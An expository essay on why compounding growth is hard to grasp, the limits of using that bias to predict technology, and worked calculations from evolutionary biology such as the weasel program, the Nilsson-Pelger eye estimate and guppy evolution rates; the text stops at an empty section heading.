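# Why small changes that compound over long periods are hard to grasp, and what this means for forecasting technology

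## What compounding is and why intuition may miss it

Compounding is growth in which each change is a proportion of the total already reached, so the changes multiply. In accumulation, the amounts added do not depend on that total. Over many small steps, the results differ greatly. If a quantity grows by 1% of its starting amount at each of 365 steps, it ends at 4.65 times its start, but if it grows by 1% of the total already reached, it ends at about 37.8 times its start.

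| Steps | Adding 1% of the start | Growing by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.70 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 7.32 |
| 300 | 4.00 | 19.8 |
| 365 | 4.65 | 37.8 |

After ten steps, the compound and linear totals differ by less than half of one percent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. After 365 steps, the compound total is eight times the linear one. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people who judge compound growth without calculating mostly guess too low, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Many writers use the same bias to explain forecasts that underestimate technological progress, but that explanation needs more support than it usually gets.

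### The forms that growth can take

Accumulation follows $N_t = N_0 + at$, where $N_0$ is the starting amount, $a$ is the amount added each period and $t$ is the number of periods. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) gives the example of an author who has six pages and writes five more every day, so the page count goes 6, 11, 16, 21.

A quantity that starts at $N_0$ and compounds over $t$ periods reaches $N_t = N_0(1+r_1)(1+r_2)\cdots(1+r_t)$, where each $r$ is the proportional change in one period. The rates can differ between periods. For example, successive rises of 10%, 5% and 20% produce a total rise of 38.6%, while adding them would give 35%. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% turns 100 into 99.

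Exponential growth is the special case of compounding in which a quantity grows by the same proportion $r$ in each equal period, so that $N_t = N_0(1+r)^t$. In everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast, but exponential growth can be slow. A quantity that grows by 0.1% a year takes about 693 years to double. Growth can also speed up without being exponential. The squares (1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49) grow by more at each step, and they match or exceed repeated doubling (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64) until the seventh term.

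An exponentially growing quantity doubles every $\ln 2 / \ln(1+r)$ periods, where $r$ is the growth rate per period. A good mental shortcut for this doubling time is to divide 72 by the percentage growth per period. At 8% the shortcut gives 9 periods, which is almost exact, but at 50% it gives 1.44 when the true figure is 1.71. At 1% it gives 72, and the true figure is 69.7. The 365 steps of 1% therefore contain a little over five doublings, and five doublings multiply the starting quantity by 32.

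In the *English transcript of Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, a public lecture, the physicist Albert Bartlett divided 70 instead, which suits low rates better. Using 70 also means that growth of $n$% a year for 70 years, about one lifetime, multiplies a quantity by roughly $2^n$. A newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, once asked the nine members of the city council what rate of population growth would be good for the town, and their answers ranged from 1% to 5% a year. Over 70 years, 1% growth doubles the population and 5% makes it 32 times as large by Bartlett's rule (30 times with annual compounding), though the two rates sound similar.

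In hyperbolic growth, the proportional growth rate rises with the total. The simplest version is $N = C/(T-t)$, where $N$ is the quantity at time $t$, $C$ sets the scale and $T$ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. If $C$ and $T$ are both 20 and time is in years, the quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after 10 years, 4 after 15 and 8 after 17.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the quantity grows without limit as 20 years approaches.

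No real quantity can follow a hyperbolic curve all the way to infinity, though one may follow it for a surprisingly long time. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering some two thousand years, and found that it ran to infinity on 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve was closer to the actual population in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographic projections were, but population began to fall behind it from about 1993, partly because birth rates declined. The formula therefore failed even though it had fitted two millennia of data well and then given decent forecasts for about thirty years.

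An S-curve starts out nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve, $dN/dt = rN(1 - N/K)$, where $N$ is the quantity, $dN/dt$ is its growth per unit of time, $K$ is the ceiling and $r$ is the growth rate when $N$ is far below $K$. If $r$ is 10% a year and the ceiling is 1,000, the quantity grows at 9.9% a year when it is 10, 5% when it is 500 and 1% when it is 900. Early measurements of an S-curve are therefore almost the same as those of an exponential, and they provide very little information about where the ceiling is. Teichman and Zamir point out that the exponential spread of a contagious disease can end once infection or vaccination has removed enough of the potential hosts.

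A logarithmic scale helps to tell these shapes apart. Equal distances on it represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, because $\log N_t = \log N_0 + t\log(1+r)$. Hyperbolic growth still bends upwards, while accumulation and the S-curve bend towards the horizontal. Bartlett had a class of non-science students plot the price of gall bladder surgery on such a scale, starting from 361 dollars in 1950. The first four points lay on a line representing growth of about 6% a year, and the later ones on a steeper line of almost 10%. He then told the students to extend the steeper line to the year 2000, where it reached 25,000 dollars.

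That last step is trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by assuming that a measured rate of change will continue. The plot makes this easy, perhaps too easy. It had just shown a rate changing, and laying a ruler along the newest points gives no reason to expect the newest rate to last.

### The chessboard and the late arrival of growth

The most familiar illustration of compounding is a legend about the invention of chess, which Teichman and Zamir take from the biographical dictionary of the medieval scholar Ibn Khallikan. A ruler offers the inventor, Sissa ibn Dahir, any reward he likes. Sissa asks for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on through all 64 squares. The ruler scolds him for asking so little, but then learns that he cannot supply enough wheat to meet the request.

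The total number of grains is $S = 1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{63}$. Doubling every term gives $2S = 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{64}$, and subtracting $S$ leaves $S = 2^{64} - 1$, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains. Bartlett estimated this at roughly 400 times the 1990 world wheat harvest. At 65 milligrams a grain, it is more than 1,400 times a recent world harvest. The estimates differ mainly because they assume different grain weights.

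The timing of the wheat matters more for judgement. Each square takes one grain more than all the earlier squares together, so the last square holds half of the total and the last ten hold 99.9%. Filling the first 32 squares, half the board, takes about 279 tonnes. A king could presumably supply that much, so someone who judged the process by its first half would see no cause for alarm.

Slower growth has the same property over a longer period. In the example of 365 steps of 1%, half of the final total arrives in the last 70 steps. Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), applied the point to President Carter's statement that in each of the 1950s and 1960s the world consumed more oil than in all of its previous history. Steady growth of 7% a year, which doubles consumption every ten years, is enough to produce this.

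Because most compounding growth comes late, it can be close to reaching a limit while most of the space is still empty. Bartlett imagined bacteria that double every minute, starting with one bacterium in a bottle at 11:00 and filling the bottle at noon. The bottle is 3% full at 11:55 and half full at 11:59. If the bacteria find three more bottles, quadrupling their space, they gain two minutes. A letter to a Boulder newspaper had argued that the town had no problem because it still had fifteen times as much open space as it had used. In Bartlett's example, a bottle with that ratio of empty to used space would be full in four minutes.

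The story does assume that the doubling continues until there is no room left. World oil production had grown at close to 7% a year for about a century, but it stopped growing at that rate in the 1970s, when OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, raised its prices. American electricity use had a similar history of 7% growth, which also ended, as Bartlett himself said. The arithmetic was right in both cases, but it assumed a constant rate, and the rate changed long before the resource ran out.

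### Three difficulties that need not occur together

Writers who call compounding hard to grasp often merge three separate difficulties. One is that each step may be too small to notice. Bartlett remarked that a news story reporting growth of 7% a year disturbs nobody, but a headline announcing that crime has doubled in a decade disturbs people, although both describe the same growth. Small steps are also hard to notice when change simply adds up, as with the hour hand of a clock, which moves too slowly to see.

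Another difficulty is that the steps multiply. A person who adds them will get the wrong answer however clearly he sees each one, and on the chessboard every step is a doubling that nobody could overlook. Knowing the formula may not supply a feel for its results, either. Bartlett, in *Exponential Recollections*, told how he once worked out the life of American coal reserves, which people commonly described as enough for 500 years at present rates of consumption. With growing consumption his calculator gave 46 years. He entered the numbers again, suspected the machine, and finally did the sum by hand with a table of logarithms, which gave 46 years. (A 500-year stock does last about 46 years if consumption grows by some 8% annually, so the "modest" growth rate he mentioned may have been less modest than it sounds.)

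Compounding can also be hard to grasp because the time span may exceed anything a person has experienced. Bartlett calculated that one dollar at 5% interest, compounded continuously, becomes 72 billion dollars in 500 years. Simple interest, which adds five cents a year, would make it 26 dollars. Compounding accounts for the difference, but the 500 years are hard to grasp too, because no saver has ever watched an account for that long. Long spans can be hard to grasp even when nothing compounds. It is easy to calculate that land rising by a millimetre a year rises by a kilometre in a million years, but nobody can picture a million years.

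Evolution involves steps too small to notice over periods too long to experience, and Darwin based his case for natural selection on slight variations preserved over such periods. The spread of a variant, at least, also compounds. If its carriers leave 1% more offspring than the rest, their share of the population grows by about 1% a generation while they are still rare. Whether successive changes to a body multiply, add up or cancel one another has to be measured.

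Calculating compound interest is mostly multiplication. The interest added each month may be small, but it appears on the bank statement, and a mortgage or pension runs for a long time but within a single lifetime. Experience still helps only a little, because most people save for retirement only once.

The difficulty in grasping a fast epidemic is almost entirely one of multiplication, because the time span is short and the proportional step is large. If cases double every three days, they rise by 26% a day and a thousandfold in a month. Even so, a rise from ten cases to twenty in a big city may go unnoticed. Misjudging an epidemic is therefore evidence of how people handle multiplication, but only weak evidence of whether they can think in millions of years. Similarly, someone who finds evolution hard to believe may have made no arithmetical mistake.

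### Three claims about technology

The argument from compounding to technology contains three claims:

- People underestimate compounding.
- Technology compounds.
- Forecasts of technology are therefore too slow.

Claims about how people predict change, how fast a technology is growing, and whether society will underestimate that growth are often presented as one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), for example, says that people tend to predict linear change, cites several measures of AI that have grown exponentially, and warns that society and policymakers risk underestimating how fast and disruptive the change will be. It adds that it remains to be seen whether the trend in one of these measures, the difficulty of the tasks that AI models complete, carries over to real-world work. The warning may well be right, but each claim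 could be true while the others were false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Bartlett opened *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, a lecture he gave more than 1,700 times, by saying that humanity's greatest shortcoming is "our inability to understand the exponential function". This is the popular form of the claim that people underestimate compounding. People can go wrong in at least two ways. They may know that a quantity grows exponentially and still guess too low, or they may be able to do the sum but never see that it applies. After one lecture, a banker asked Bartlett whether this was the arithmetic of compound interest. When Bartlett said it was, the banker replied that he had known it applied to dollars but not to people. One banker proves little, but the distinction matters because practice at estimating would not help him recognise where the arithmetic applies.

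The claim that technology compounds can be tested only for a measurable quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the price of a solar panel, and different quantities may change in different ways. The choice of unit can also determine whether growth is linear or exponential. For example, if a sound gains ten decibels a year, its level in decibels grows linearly, but its power grows tenfold each year. Scholars also disagree about how technology usually grows. Teichman and Zamir cite a 2010 article by John Golden, who argued that technological progress usually follows a power law, in which a quantity grows in proportion to a fixed power of time, such as its square. A quantity that grows as the square of time increases by more each year but takes longer and longer to double.

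The last claim depends mainly on the inference introduced by "therefore," which is valid only if forecasters judge growth by eye, as the subjects of an experiment do, even though they could draw a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The measured rate must also hold. When growth is near a ceiling, someone who underestimates exponential growth may come closer to the truth than someone who calculates it correctly. Extrapolations of world population from the hyperbola of 1960, and of oil production from its century of 7% annual growth, were too high. Forecasts can also be too slow when forecasters understand the curve and calculate correctly but expect it to flatten sooner than it does.

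## Evolution by small steps: the argument and the calculations

### Darwin's account of the difficulty

Near the end of *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin wrote that naturalists found it hard to believe one species could give rise to another mainly because people are "always slow in admitting any great change" when they do not see the steps in between. He added that the mind cannot grasp the full meaning of a hundred million years, and "cannot add up and perceive the full effects of many slight variations" over an almost infinite number of generations. Darwin Online's record of each edition's wording shows that he kept this explanation from 1859 to 1872 but changed the number of years twice.

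Darwin wrote "add up", and the passage is about small steps over long spans of time, not multiplication. A reader who could add perfectly but thought the Earth was a few thousand years old would still have disbelieved him. The passage therefore gives little support to the idea that people resist evolution because they underestimate exponential growth. It was also a guess about psychology, and experimenters began to test such guesses only much later.

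Darwin supported his guess with a parallel from geology. Charles Lyell insisted that the slow action of waves had formed long lines of inland cliffs and hollowed out great valleys, and many geologists at first refused to believe him. Lyell took processes that anyone can watch and asked what they would do if they continued for long enough. Darwin asked his readers to treat natural selection the same way, though it is harder to watch. *Rereading Darwin* (American Scientist, 2012) quotes a comparison by Lyell that Darwin admired, in which the inorganic world moves like the minute hand of a clock and the living world like the hour hand.

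Darwin had tried the method himself. In the first edition he estimated how long the sea had taken to strip the Weald, a district of southern England, of the rock that once covered it. He assumed that waves cut back a 500-foot cliff by an inch a century, allowed for the greater thickness of the Weald's rocks, and arrived at about 300 million years. In this calculation the erosion adds up without compounding, so any error in the assumed rate directly affects the answer. His estimate was much too high, and he had dropped the calculation by the third edition, in 1861. He told Lyell that he had burnt his fingers.

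The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then calculated from the cooling of the Earth that the planet was about 100 million years old, a third of the time Darwin had allowed for one English district. The present figure is 4,540 million years, so Kelvin's error was larger than Darwin's. According to American Scientist, Kelvin was wrong because he did not know about the heat from radioactive decay and ignored convection inside the Earth.

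These disputes probably explain why the number in Darwin's passage fell. It was "a hundred million years" up to the edition of 1866, "even ten million" in 1869 and "even a million" in 1872. Darwin gave no reason in the passage. By 1869, however, Kelvin had put the age of the entire Earth at a hundred million years, and Darwin had reworked his chapter on geological time, adding a subheading about rates of deposition and erosion. There he used the work of the geologist James Croll, who had calculated from the sediment in rivers that erosion could remove 1,000 feet of solid rock in six million years. Darwin suspected that this rate was too high, but found it surprising even if halved or quartered. If erosion could do so much in a few million years, he no longer needed hundreds of millions to make his point.

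The smaller number makes the psychological claim bolder, because anyone who cannot grasp a million years cannot grasp a hundred million either. To help people picture a million years, Croll suggested stretching a strip of paper 83 feet 4 inches long along the wall of a hall and marking off a tenth of an inch at one end. The strip stands for a million years and the tenth of an inch for a century. Darwin added in 1869 that several breeders had greatly altered some of the higher animals within a single lifetime, so even a century was long enough for two breeders to work in succession. He did not think that wild species changed as quickly.

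### Keeping partial successes

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the zoologist Richard Dawkins repeated Darwin's point about time. Human brains are suited to events that last from seconds to decades, he wrote, and they misjudge by many orders of magnitude what is probable over longer periods. But he put more effort into correcting another mistake. Many people who reject evolution picture it as a single leap in which parts come together by luck to make a working organ, then calculate the odds against the leap and conclude that it cannot have happened.

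His example is haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood. One of its four chains has 146 amino acids, and living things commonly use 20 kinds of amino acid, so the number of possible chains of that length is $20^{146}$, or about 1 followed by 190 zeros. Nobody could expect to get the right chain by shuffling amino acids at random. Dawkins accepted the arithmetic but denied that it describes evolution. He called the shuffling single-step selection, meaning that each attempt starts afresh. He argued that evolution works by cumulative selection, in which each improvement survives and becomes the starting point for the next.

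To show how much this matters, he took a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. A monkey typing at random on 26 capital letters and a space bar has one chance in 27 of getting each character right. It has to get all of them right in the same attempt, so the chances multiply, and the number of possible strings is

$$27^{28} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{40}.$$

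Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about $10^{30}$ years to find the line in this way. He then changed the program. It still began with 28 random characters, but now it copied them many times with occasional random errors, chose the copy closest to the target, and copied that one in turn. After ten generations the phrase was still gibberish, and after thirty it read METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL. The program reached the target in generation 43. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations, and a faster version of the program finished in 11 seconds.

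A simpler version of the search explains the difference. Suppose that someone tries the characters one position at a time and learns at once whether each is right. He needs at most 27 attempts for each of the 28 positions, or $27 \times 28 = 756$ in all. The attempts for each position are added rather than multiplied because each correct character is kept. Dawkins's program was less orderly, since a copying error could spoil a correct letter, but it also saved time by keeping partial successes.

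Someone who rejects evolution because of the haemoglobin number has therefore multiplied correctly but applied the result to a process in which the improbabilities do not multiply.

The weasel program is also misleading, as Dawkins himself said, because it selects phrases by their likeness to a distant target, and evolution has no such target. A phrase with half its letters right is still nonsense, and it survives only because the programmer has stored the target phrase. In nature a variant spreads because its carriers survive or reproduce better now, whatever it might later lead to. Dawkins therefore wrote a second program, in which nine numerical "genes" control the drawing of branching figures and there is no target picture.

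The weasel program therefore illustrates what cumulative selection can do when every step brings an advantage. Explaining how a real organ evolved also requires showing that a series of such steps exists and is short enough for the time available.

### An eye in 1,829 steps

The eye is the usual test case, partly because Darwin himself raised it as a difficulty. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) used optics to find a route from a patch of light-sensitive cells to an eye with a focused lens, and estimated how long it would take.

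They began with a flat circular patch of light-sensitive cells, with dark pigment behind it and a transparent protective layer on top. With this patch, an animal can tell light from dark but cannot see an image. If the patch sinks into a pit, the rim shades some of the cells from light on one side, and the animal can tell roughly where the light comes from. Deepening the pit is the quickest way to sharpen vision until the pit is as deep as it is wide. After that, narrowing the opening works better and produces a pinhole eye.

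A pinhole eye can improve only up to a point without a lens. In the model, the lens begins as a small local rise in the transparent material's refractive index, a measure of how strongly it bends light. The lens then becomes spherical and moves to the centre of curvature of the retina, while a flat iris forms from the edge of the opening. Finally, the focal length shortens until it equals the distance to the retina, and the image is sharp. The result has the geometry of a fish's eye, and according to the model, each stage gives better vision than the one before.

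Nilsson and Pelger measured the whole route in changes of 1%. David Berlinski (2003), in *A scientific scandal*, attacked their paper in the magazine *Commentary*, but he also set out its arithmetic clearly enough for anyone to check. The route takes 1,829 steps, which compound:

$$1.01^{1829} \approx 80{,}129{,}540.$$

Adding 1% of the starting amount 1,829 times would give a factor of only 19.3. The 80 million is the product of changes to different features, not the size of any one part. Some steps change a length, others a width and others the concentration of protein in the lens. If all the steps lengthened a ten-centimetre finger, it would end up 8,000 kilometres long.

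Nilsson and Pelger converted steps into generations with a standard formula from the study of inherited traits, $R = h^2 i V m$, where $m$ is the average value of a trait and $R$ is the change in that average in one generation. They assumed values for $h^2$, $i$ and $V$.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability, $h^2$ | 0.50 | the share of the parents' advantage that offspring inherit |
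| Selection intensity, $i$ | 0.01 | how far breeding parents exceed the average, in standard deviations |
| Coefficient of variation, $V$ | 0.01 | the standard deviation as a share of the average |

With these values, a standard deviation is 1% of the average, and the animals that breed exceed the average by a hundredth of that, or 0.01%. Their offspring inherit half of this difference, so the trait changes by 0.005% a generation, and a 1% step takes about 199 generations. The whole route takes $n$ generations, where $1.00005^n = 80{,}129{,}540$, so $n = 363{,}992$. Small aquatic animals typically have one generation a year, so the route would take them about 364,000 years.

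The word "pessimistic" in the title refers to the low values in the table. If selection and variation were both ten times weaker, the route would take 36 million generations. Because change compounds, the time depends much less on the total amount of change than on these values. A route that needed a thousand times as much change, 80 billion instead of 80 million, would take only 38% longer. Disagreement about the estimate should therefore focus on the rate.

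The result spread widely. BioNumbers' *Number of generations, under selection for improved visual acuity*, an entry in a Harvard database of biological quantities, gives it as fewer than 400,000 generations and cites it through a 2006 review in *Science*. The figure depends on three assumed values and an evolutionary path that two people worked out from optics, but readers can easily mistake it for a measurement when it appears alone.

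### Objections and replies

Many of Berlinski's objections concern what the model leaves out. It starts with working light-sensitive cells and does not explain where they came from. It does not include nerves, blood vessels, an eye socket or the chemistry of detecting light. It also counts the benefit of each change but not any harm to the rest of the animal. Berlinski is right about these omissions, and the missing figures cannot be calculated from optics. The estimate of 364,000 generations therefore covers only the evolution of the eye's shape, not the evolution of sight as a whole.

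Berlinski also complained that Nilsson and Pelger never showed how they reached 1,829, the number on which everything else depends. Readers should be able to check it, but an error would have to be enormous to matter. He suggested that evolution tinkers, so that each step might add only half as much sharpness as the model allows. This would double the time to about 728,000 generations.

A more basic objection is that the model contains no random variation or natural selection, because Nilsson and Pelger chose every change themselves. To show what chance would do, Berlinski turned the word "at" into "do" by way of "ao". A designer needs two changes, but someone drawing letters at random would need 676 tries on average (26 × 26). That figure is correct only if both letters have to be correct on the same try. If the first correct letter stays in place during the search for the second, the average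 is 52 (26 + 26). His example therefore assumes that all the changes must happen at once, which is the mistake the weasel program was meant to correct.

He could answer that "ao" is not a word, so nothing would keep it in place. The geneticist H. Allen Orr, replying to an earlier essay by Berlinski, took seriously the related question of how random changes to DNA can produce anything useful when random changes to English produce gibberish. For the shape of the eye there is at least a partial answer, because a slightly deeper pit gives slightly better vision, and Berlinski accepted that optics supports this in general terms. The formula also includes selection and variation, as $i$ and $V$. But the result depends on useful variation never running out and on selection pushing the same way for 364,000 generations. These are strong assumptions, and field measurements show that selection often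 changes direction.

A model that generates changes at random can give some idea of how much chance slows evolution. In a 2007 undergraduate physics thesis at Indiana University, Dov Rhodes used genetic algorithms, programs that vary candidate solutions at random and keep the better ones. He concluded in the abstract that a calculation without chance underestimates the time needed at least fivefold, because it ignores paths that lead only to a local optimum. Pos-Darwinista's *Rhodes detona a pesquisa de Nilsson e Pelger* (2013), a blog post whose title means "Rhodes blows up Nilsson and Pelger's research", reproduces the abstract. An undergraduate thesis is weak evidence, and a factor of five would raise Nilsson and Pelger's estimate only to 1.8 million generations.

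Berlinski's criticism of how other people had described the paper was better supported. According to his quotations, Dawkins wrote in *River Out of Eden* (1995) that Nilsson and Pelger had set up computer models, and that the model eye changed at random and deformed itself on the computer screen. When Berlinski wrote to Nilsson in 2001, Nilsson replied that the paper was not based on a computer simulation. He added that he was working on one, and that making it behave like real evolution was not simple. *The Evolution of Complex Organs*, an article in an education journal, likewise calls the work a theoretical model and warns readers against the word "simulation".

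The physicist Matt Young, who had also used the word, defended himself by saying that Nilsson and Pelger must have used a computer unless they did the sums by hand. This misses the point, because a program in which random changes led to an eye would be much stronger evidence than a route that two biologists had laid out in advance. Berlinski went on to call the affair scientific fraud, but his evidence shows only that Dawkins and others described the work wrongly, which does not change the arithmetic.

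### How a slight advantage spreads

The eye calculation follows the average of a trait. Population genetics can also follow one inherited variant as it spreads, and here the compounding is plainer. Take the simplest case, a large population in which each individual either carries the variant or does not, and suppose that carriers leave 0.1% more offspring than the others. If $p$ is the carriers' share of the population, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 0.1% every generation:

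$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1.001)^t$$

Starting from one individual in a million, the variant spreads as follows.

| Carriers' share of the population | Generations from the start |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,912 |
| 1% | 9,225 |
| 50% | 13,822 |
| 99% | 18,420 |

The variant takes half of the total time to reach 1% of the population. A naturalist who examined a hundred animals in generation 6,912 would have a 90% chance of finding no carriers. The share follows an S-curve, and even at its steepest, when half the population carries the variant, it rises by only 0.025 percentage points a generation, too little for any observer to notice. Yet for an animal that breeds once a year, the whole spread takes 18,420 years, or about 18 inches on Croll's strip of paper.

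Darwin's phrase "add up" is misleading here. If the share rose each generation by the same amount as in the first, it would take about 500 million generations to reach one half. Someone who added the steps would conclude that such a small advantage was useless.

The formula leaves out luck, which matters most at the beginning. The carrier of a new variant may die young or leave no offspring for reasons unrelated to the variant. The chance that a new variant survives this stage is roughly twice its advantage, so one with an advantage of 0.1% disappears about 499 times out of 500. Such a variant will usually have to arise many times before one copy survives and spreads as the table describes.

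A 1% change in shape takes only 199 generations in the eye calculation, far fewer than the table would imply, because the two describe different situations. Nilsson and Pelger assume that the population already contains many variants that affect the trait, and that selection makes all the helpful ones slightly more common at once. If each step required a new variant to arise and then spread, 1,829 steps at 18,420 generations each would take about 34 million generations.

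Life has existed for at least 3,500 million years, so at a generation a year even this slow version would take about 1% of the time available. The original estimate would take about 0.01%, or some 30 feet of Croll's 83-foot strip. It fits inside the million years that Darwin, by 1872, thought the mind could not grasp. This is a good answer to the objection that there was too little time for small steps to build the shape of an eye. It is not evidence that any animal's ancestors followed this route, because many other routes, including some with long pauses and reversals, would also have fitted into the time. Choosing among them requires evidence from fossils, genomes and living populations.

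## Evolution as measured: when small changes add up and when they cancel

Biologists generally measure much faster evolution in living populations than palaeontologists do in fossils. Guppies in Trinidad, for example, have changed within a few years at rates thousands of times higher than those of long fossil trends. If large evolutionary changes were simply the sum of small ones, the two rates should be similar, so something must stop most small changes from adding up.

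### Guppies, finches and the darwin

Comparing a fish over four years with a horse over five million requires a common unit. In 1949 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane suggested the darwin, a change by a factor of $e$ (about 2.718) per million years. A trait that goes from $x_1$ to $x_2$ in $t$ million years has evolved at

$$\frac{\ln x_2 - \ln x_1}{t}\ \text{darwins.}$$

Because the darwin is defined using logarithms, it measures proportional change, so a trait that increases at a steady rate in darwins grows exponentially. At 10,000 darwins, a trait grows by almost exactly 1% a year and doubles in 69 years. At one darwin, doubling takes 693,000 years.

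*Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies* (Reznick, Shaw and colleagues, 1997) measured how fast guppies evolve in the wild. In the lower parts of Trinidad's streams, guppies live with larger fish, some of which prefer to eat full-grown guppies. Waterfalls keep most of these predators out of the upper parts. The guppies downstream mature younger and at a smaller size, which makes them more likely to reproduce before a predator eats them.

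In each of two streams, the Aripo and the El Cedro, researchers moved guppies from below a waterfall to a stretch above it that had none. Years later they bred fish from both places in the laboratory for two generations under the same conditions, then compared them. Any remaining difference was presumably inherited.

| Stream and years since the transplant | Trait | Below the falls | Above the falls | Rate in darwins |
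|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aripo, 11 | Male age at maturity | 48.6 days | 58.2 days | 16,400 |
| Aripo, 11 | Female weight at first birth | 162.3 mg | 189.2 mg | 13,900 |
| El Cedro, 4 | Male age at maturity | 60.6 days | 72.7 days | 45,000 |
| El Cedro, 4 | Female age at first birth | 94.1 days | 95.5 days | 3,700 |

The transplanted fish had become more like the guppies that live naturally above waterfalls. They evolved at rates similar to those experimenters get by artificial selection in the laboratory. But the lowest rate in the table comes from a difference too small to be statistically significant. Females evolved more slowly than males, apparently because less of the variation among them was inherited.

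The highest rate also depends on the period over which it was measured, because the El Cedro males seem to have finished evolving within four years. At four years, males from above the falls matured 12.1 days later than those from below. When the researchers repeated the test at nine years, in similar conditions, the difference was 10.2 days. The total change was no larger but was spread over nine years instead of four, so the rate falls to about 18,000 darwins.

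Selection on Darwin's finches can reverse direction within a few years. Peter and Rosemary Grant ringed and measured these birds for decades, mainly on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. During the drought of 1977, small seeds ran short, and birds with deep beaks survived better because they could crack large seeds. After the heavy rains of 1983, small seeds were plentiful again, and selection favoured smaller beaks. Suppose the average beak deepens by 4% in one year and loses the gain over the next seven. The measured rate of evolution is then about 39,000 darwins over the first year, but zero over all eight.

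### Rates too fast to last

No lineage could have kept up the guppies' rates in one direction for long. A rate of 10,000 darwins, which is slower than most of those in the table, would multiply a trait in only 1,000 years by

$$e^{10{,}000 \times 0.001} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000.$$

The Aripo males weighed 76 milligrams at maturity after eleven years above the falls. At 10,000 darwins, their descendants would weigh 1.7 kilograms after 1,000 years and 37 tonnes after 2,000. At the same rate, a mammal lineage could go from the 3 grams of the least shrew to the 100 tonnes of a blue whale in about 1,700 years.

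In *The Paradox of the Visibly Irrelevant*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used this kind of calculation to argue that any change fast enough for a researcher to detect within a few years is far too fast to be the steady source of a long trend. He put major trends in the fossil record at generally 0.1 to 1.0 darwins. (He misdefined the darwin in terms of standard deviations, but the guppy rates he quoted use the correct unit.) Nilsson and Pelger's eye calculation assumed about 50 darwins, which is conservative compared with the guppy rates but fifty times the top of Gould's range. If lineages had always evolved at guppy rates, the path from fish to human would have taken a geological moment instead of more than 400 million years.

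Short studies report high rates of evolution partly because slower change is too small for them to detect. In the El Cedro experiment, a rate of one darwin would have raised the age at which males mature by 21 seconds in four years. Given the scatter in the measurements, a difference of less than about four days would have looked like chance, so the experiment could hardly have detected a rate below about 17,000 darwins in this trait.

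Reznick and colleagues concluded more hopefully from the same guppies that natural selection is fast enough to account for the patterns in the fossil record. This is compatible with Gould's arithmetic, because a process that can produce a change in a thousand years can certainly produce it in a million. Biologists then have to explain why selection usually produces so little change or, as Gould put it, how to slow the measured rates down.

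Small changes can fail to add up for ordinary reasons. The male guppies stopped changing once they suited their new home, and the finches' changes reversed. A population may also die out, and its changes are then lost. In 1977 and 1981 the ecologist Tom Schoener and his colleagues put groups of five or ten lizards on 14 small islands in the Bahamas that had no lizards. By 1991 the lizards had shorter legs, as the researchers had predicted for animals that perch on thin twigs, though nobody had shown that the change was inherited. Jonathan Losos, who led the study of their legs, expected hurricanes to wipe out such colonies sooner or later.

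### Why measured rates fall over longer intervals

The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich reported in 1983 that measured rates of evolution fall as the measuring interval lengthens. *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (Gingerich, 2001) uses simple simulations to show how this can happen. In them, three lineages each change by a tenth of a standard deviation every generation. One always moves in the same direction, another moves up or down at random, and the third reverses direction every time. Their net changes soon differ greatly.

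| Direction of the steps | Net change after 100 generations | Net change after 10,000 generations | Average rate over 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Chosen by chance (typical result) | 1 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Reversed every time | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.00001 |

All the figures are in standard deviations. On a log-log plot of rate against interval, the steady lineage gives a flat line. The random one has a slope of about −0.5, because its typical net change grows with the square root of time, and the reversing one has a slope of −1.

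Gingerich then compared these slopes with real data. Six lines of laboratory mice that Douglas Falconer had bred for large size over 23 generations gave a slope of −0.24, fairly close to the steady case. A large collection of fossil rates gave −1.02, almost exactly the slope for steps that cancel. Gingerich extended such fitted lines back to an interval of one generation and estimated that populations commonly change by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation. On this reading, evolution is fast in every generation, but most of the changes cancel over time.

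But the slope is weaker evidence than it looks. A rate is change divided by time, so a plot of rates against time is a plot of a fraction against its own denominator. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, showed that falling rates are almost inevitable in such a plot. They found the pattern even in records of bodily change within a single generation, mostly in long-lived fish. The slope there did not differ significantly from −1, although change within one generation cannot be evolution across generations.

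De Lisle and Svensson recommended looking at the amount of change itself. In 5,392 records of body size in vertebrates, they found that this amount was largely unrelated to the time interval, except over the longest intervals. This agrees with the main observation in Hansen's *Three modes of evolution?* (2024), that changes measured over a hundred years are as large as changes measured over a hundred thousand. Hansen also divided evolution into three phases, each with its own slope. De Lisle and Svensson found no strong support for that division, but whatever the slopes, body size usually changes no more over an interval a thousand times longer.

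### Stasis and punctuated equilibrium

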